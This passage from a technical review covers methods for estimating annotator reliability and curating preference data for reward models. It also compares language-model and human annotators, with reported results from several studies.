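| SentPolarity (film reviews) | 84.2 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

On WikiAttack, REALM with one label per item did better than Dawid–Skene with all the labels. A model trained on correct labels scored 96.3. On WikiToxicity and SentPolarity, training on the majority vote did worse than training on every label. REALM made almost no difference on GoEmotions, which trained annotators of similar quality had labelled.

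These tests favour the method because the researchers built the training sets from the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct labels, such as the top 150 and bottom 150 on WikiAttack, and left out everyone in between. A normal pool of annotators would vary less, so the gain would probably be smaller.

In a simulation where bad annotators outnumbered good ones, REALM worked much better than Dawid–Skene. One annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions. The model scored 19.4% after training on Dawid–Skene's labels, below the 25% expected from guessing, and 56.6% with REALM. REALM presumably did better because the pretrained model already favoured many of the right answers, so the good annotator's labels fitted its predictions better. It would lose this advantage on subjects the model doesn't know.

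REALM is also limited for preference labels because they usually have only two options, which makes a guess hard to distinguish from a considered answer. On one two-option dataset, it estimated the reliability of a 90% accurate annotator at 0.28. It also gives each annotator only one reliability score per task, so someone who is careful about everything except medication would get a good score and still pass on their medication errors.

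### Curating preference data

If unreliable labels still contain information, developers may not want to discard comparisons on which annotators disagree. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) ran an early test of this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's summarisation data. One set had the highest agreement, one the lowest, one a spread of agreement levels, and one was random. The set with a spread of agreement levels produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set clearly produced the least accurate.

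Their explanation is that people agree most when one summary is obviously better, so a model trained only on high-agreement comparisons learns superficial signs of quality. Expert ratings of news summaries partly support this. The table gives the correlation between these ratings and each reward model's scores.

| Training set | Relevance | Coherence | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | 0.09 | −0.13 | 0.29 |
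| Highest agreement | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Random | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

The high-agreement set did best on factual consistency, which is a substantive measure. The random and spread sets had nearly the same mix of agreement levels but scored 0.69 and 0.35 on consistency, so differences of that size may be due to chance. The low-agreement set's poor results are more convincing because they recur on every measure.

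Nvidia's researchers filtered much more strictly. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators rate each comparison from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. They averaged the three closest ratings, then discarded the 10% of tasks where even those differed by more than two points and another 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs out of roughly 10,000. *HelpSteer3-Preference* uses the same average and the same limit on disagreement.

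The filters raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.878, but that rise isn't good evidence of accuracy. If five people label a comparison by tossing coins, at least three will always match, so keeping the three closest labels would produce perfect agreement from random labels. The training results are better evidence. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer2's ratings and these preferences scored 94.1 on the RewardBench test, the highest of more than 140 models in October 2024. A small, carefully labelled dataset can evidently be enough, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the filters from that of the annotators or the base model.

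Discarding ties may also waste useful data. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) keep ties by training the reward model towards a probability of 0.5 for each response. When they held the number of training pairs constant, including a certain proportion of ties improved the reward model. A tie between a long response and a short one could be especially useful, because it teaches the model that length alone should not raise a response's score.

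The largest published curation project is by Skywork AI, a Chinese developer. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, kept 26 million and discarded 14 million. Their process had two stages:

- **A core that people had checked.** Over eight rounds, annotators verified a set of pairs, and the team looked for the pairs that its current reward model got wrong. It then retrieved similar unverified pairs, and language models labelled those with human-labelled examples in view. This stage produced about a million pairs.
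- **Automatic expansion.** The best reward model from the first stage checked millions of further pairs. Language models relabelled those it disagreed with. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check.

In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced no improvement over the starting model. With curation, about 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

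Human work accounted for most of the gain in a test of a single round. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score, while human filtering raised it 2.3 points above the starting model.

| What annotators used | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for the pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
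| Also search engines, language models and code execution | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The three groups of pairs had differed by up to 0.6 points before this test, so the gain of 0.4 could be due to chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. Annotators who check facts and run code must take longer over each label, so the test doesn't show which method is best for the same money. It does suggest that hiring people without giving them a way to check answers helps very little.

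The team also swapped the preferred and rejected responses in pairs from the discarded pool and added the swapped pairs to the training data, which raised the average score of its best model from 85.8 to 88.6. Most of the original labels were probably wrong, since flipping them helped. OpenAI's weaker labels, by contrast, were right more often than not, so they were worth keeping unchanged.

Filters can also keep only the examples on which two automatic annotators agree. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes such a filter for data used to train reward models that score each step of a solution. One way to label a step is to have a model finish the solution from that point several times and record how often it reaches the right answer. These labels are noisy because a model can reach the right answer after a wrong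 step. The team therefore asked a second language model to find the first mistake, and kept a solution only if both methods located the error in the same place.

About 40% of the 860,000 solutions, or roughly 344,000, passed the filter. Training on the filtered set produced a much better error-finder than training on the unfiltered noisy labels, but only about as good a one as training on the second model's labels for all 860,000. The differences were marginal when the reward models had to pick the best of several complete answers. The filter reduced the computing power needed for training but not the amount of labelling, since both methods had to label every solution first.

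### Model annotators and human annotators

Language models are cheaper than people, and the survey simulations and repeated chatbot ratings suggest that they are usually more consistent when they label the same item again. Consistent labels can still be wrong, so a comparison with people also needs evidence of accuracy.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), the broadest recent comparison, repeated the labelling from 14 political science papers. Thirteen language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers all used the same guidelines. Recent models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and the crowd workers did substantially worse. Models and people also struggled with the same texts. Clarifying a vague guideline reduced disagreement among people and among the more capable models, so clearer guidelines are worth paying for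 whichever kind of annotator a developer uses.

A narrower study of car advertisements, *Auto-Features* (2026), found a kappa of 0.68 between a model and a person and 0.64 between two people. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and only 108 tasks had labels from two people, so the study concludes only that the model was as reliable as one more human annotator.

That doesn't mean several models are as good as several people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of nine model annotators were correlated. If k annotators have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth

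k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Half of these errors came from seeing contradictions that weren't there. Some of the 51 may be mistakes in the reference labels, but a shared tendency to see contradictions is a systematic error, and a vote can't remove it.

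Shared errors can also distort the tests. Nvidia's team compared its reward model with an earlier one from Skywork on a difficult part of RewardBench. The Skywork model led by no more than 2.2 points on questions with human answer keys, but by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had supplied the answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Skywork model had learned GPT-4's judgments from its training data. Human labels carry a similar risk, because a model that repeats people's mistakes will agree with them and look accurate (*AltRA-Test*, 2026).

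Developers can get more from a model annotator by letting it give several possible labels when it is uncertain. In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to list every label that might fit, then trained a small model to choose among them. On a set of questions sorted by topic, the small model reached 87.8%, compared with 81.0% when GPT-3.5 had to give a single label. Training on the dataset's own labels gave 97.8%, so listing candidates closed less than half of the gap between single labels and the dataset's own.

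*JABER* (2026) addresses shared bias more directly. As new judgments arrive, it tracks two possible reasons for agreement, that the label is right or that the annotators share a bias. Models alone may not be able to settle which is true. A developer who asks people to check only the items on which models disagree would miss the 51 errors on which all nine models gave the same wrong answer. The developer therefore has to spend some of the human budget on a random sample of the items on which the models agree.
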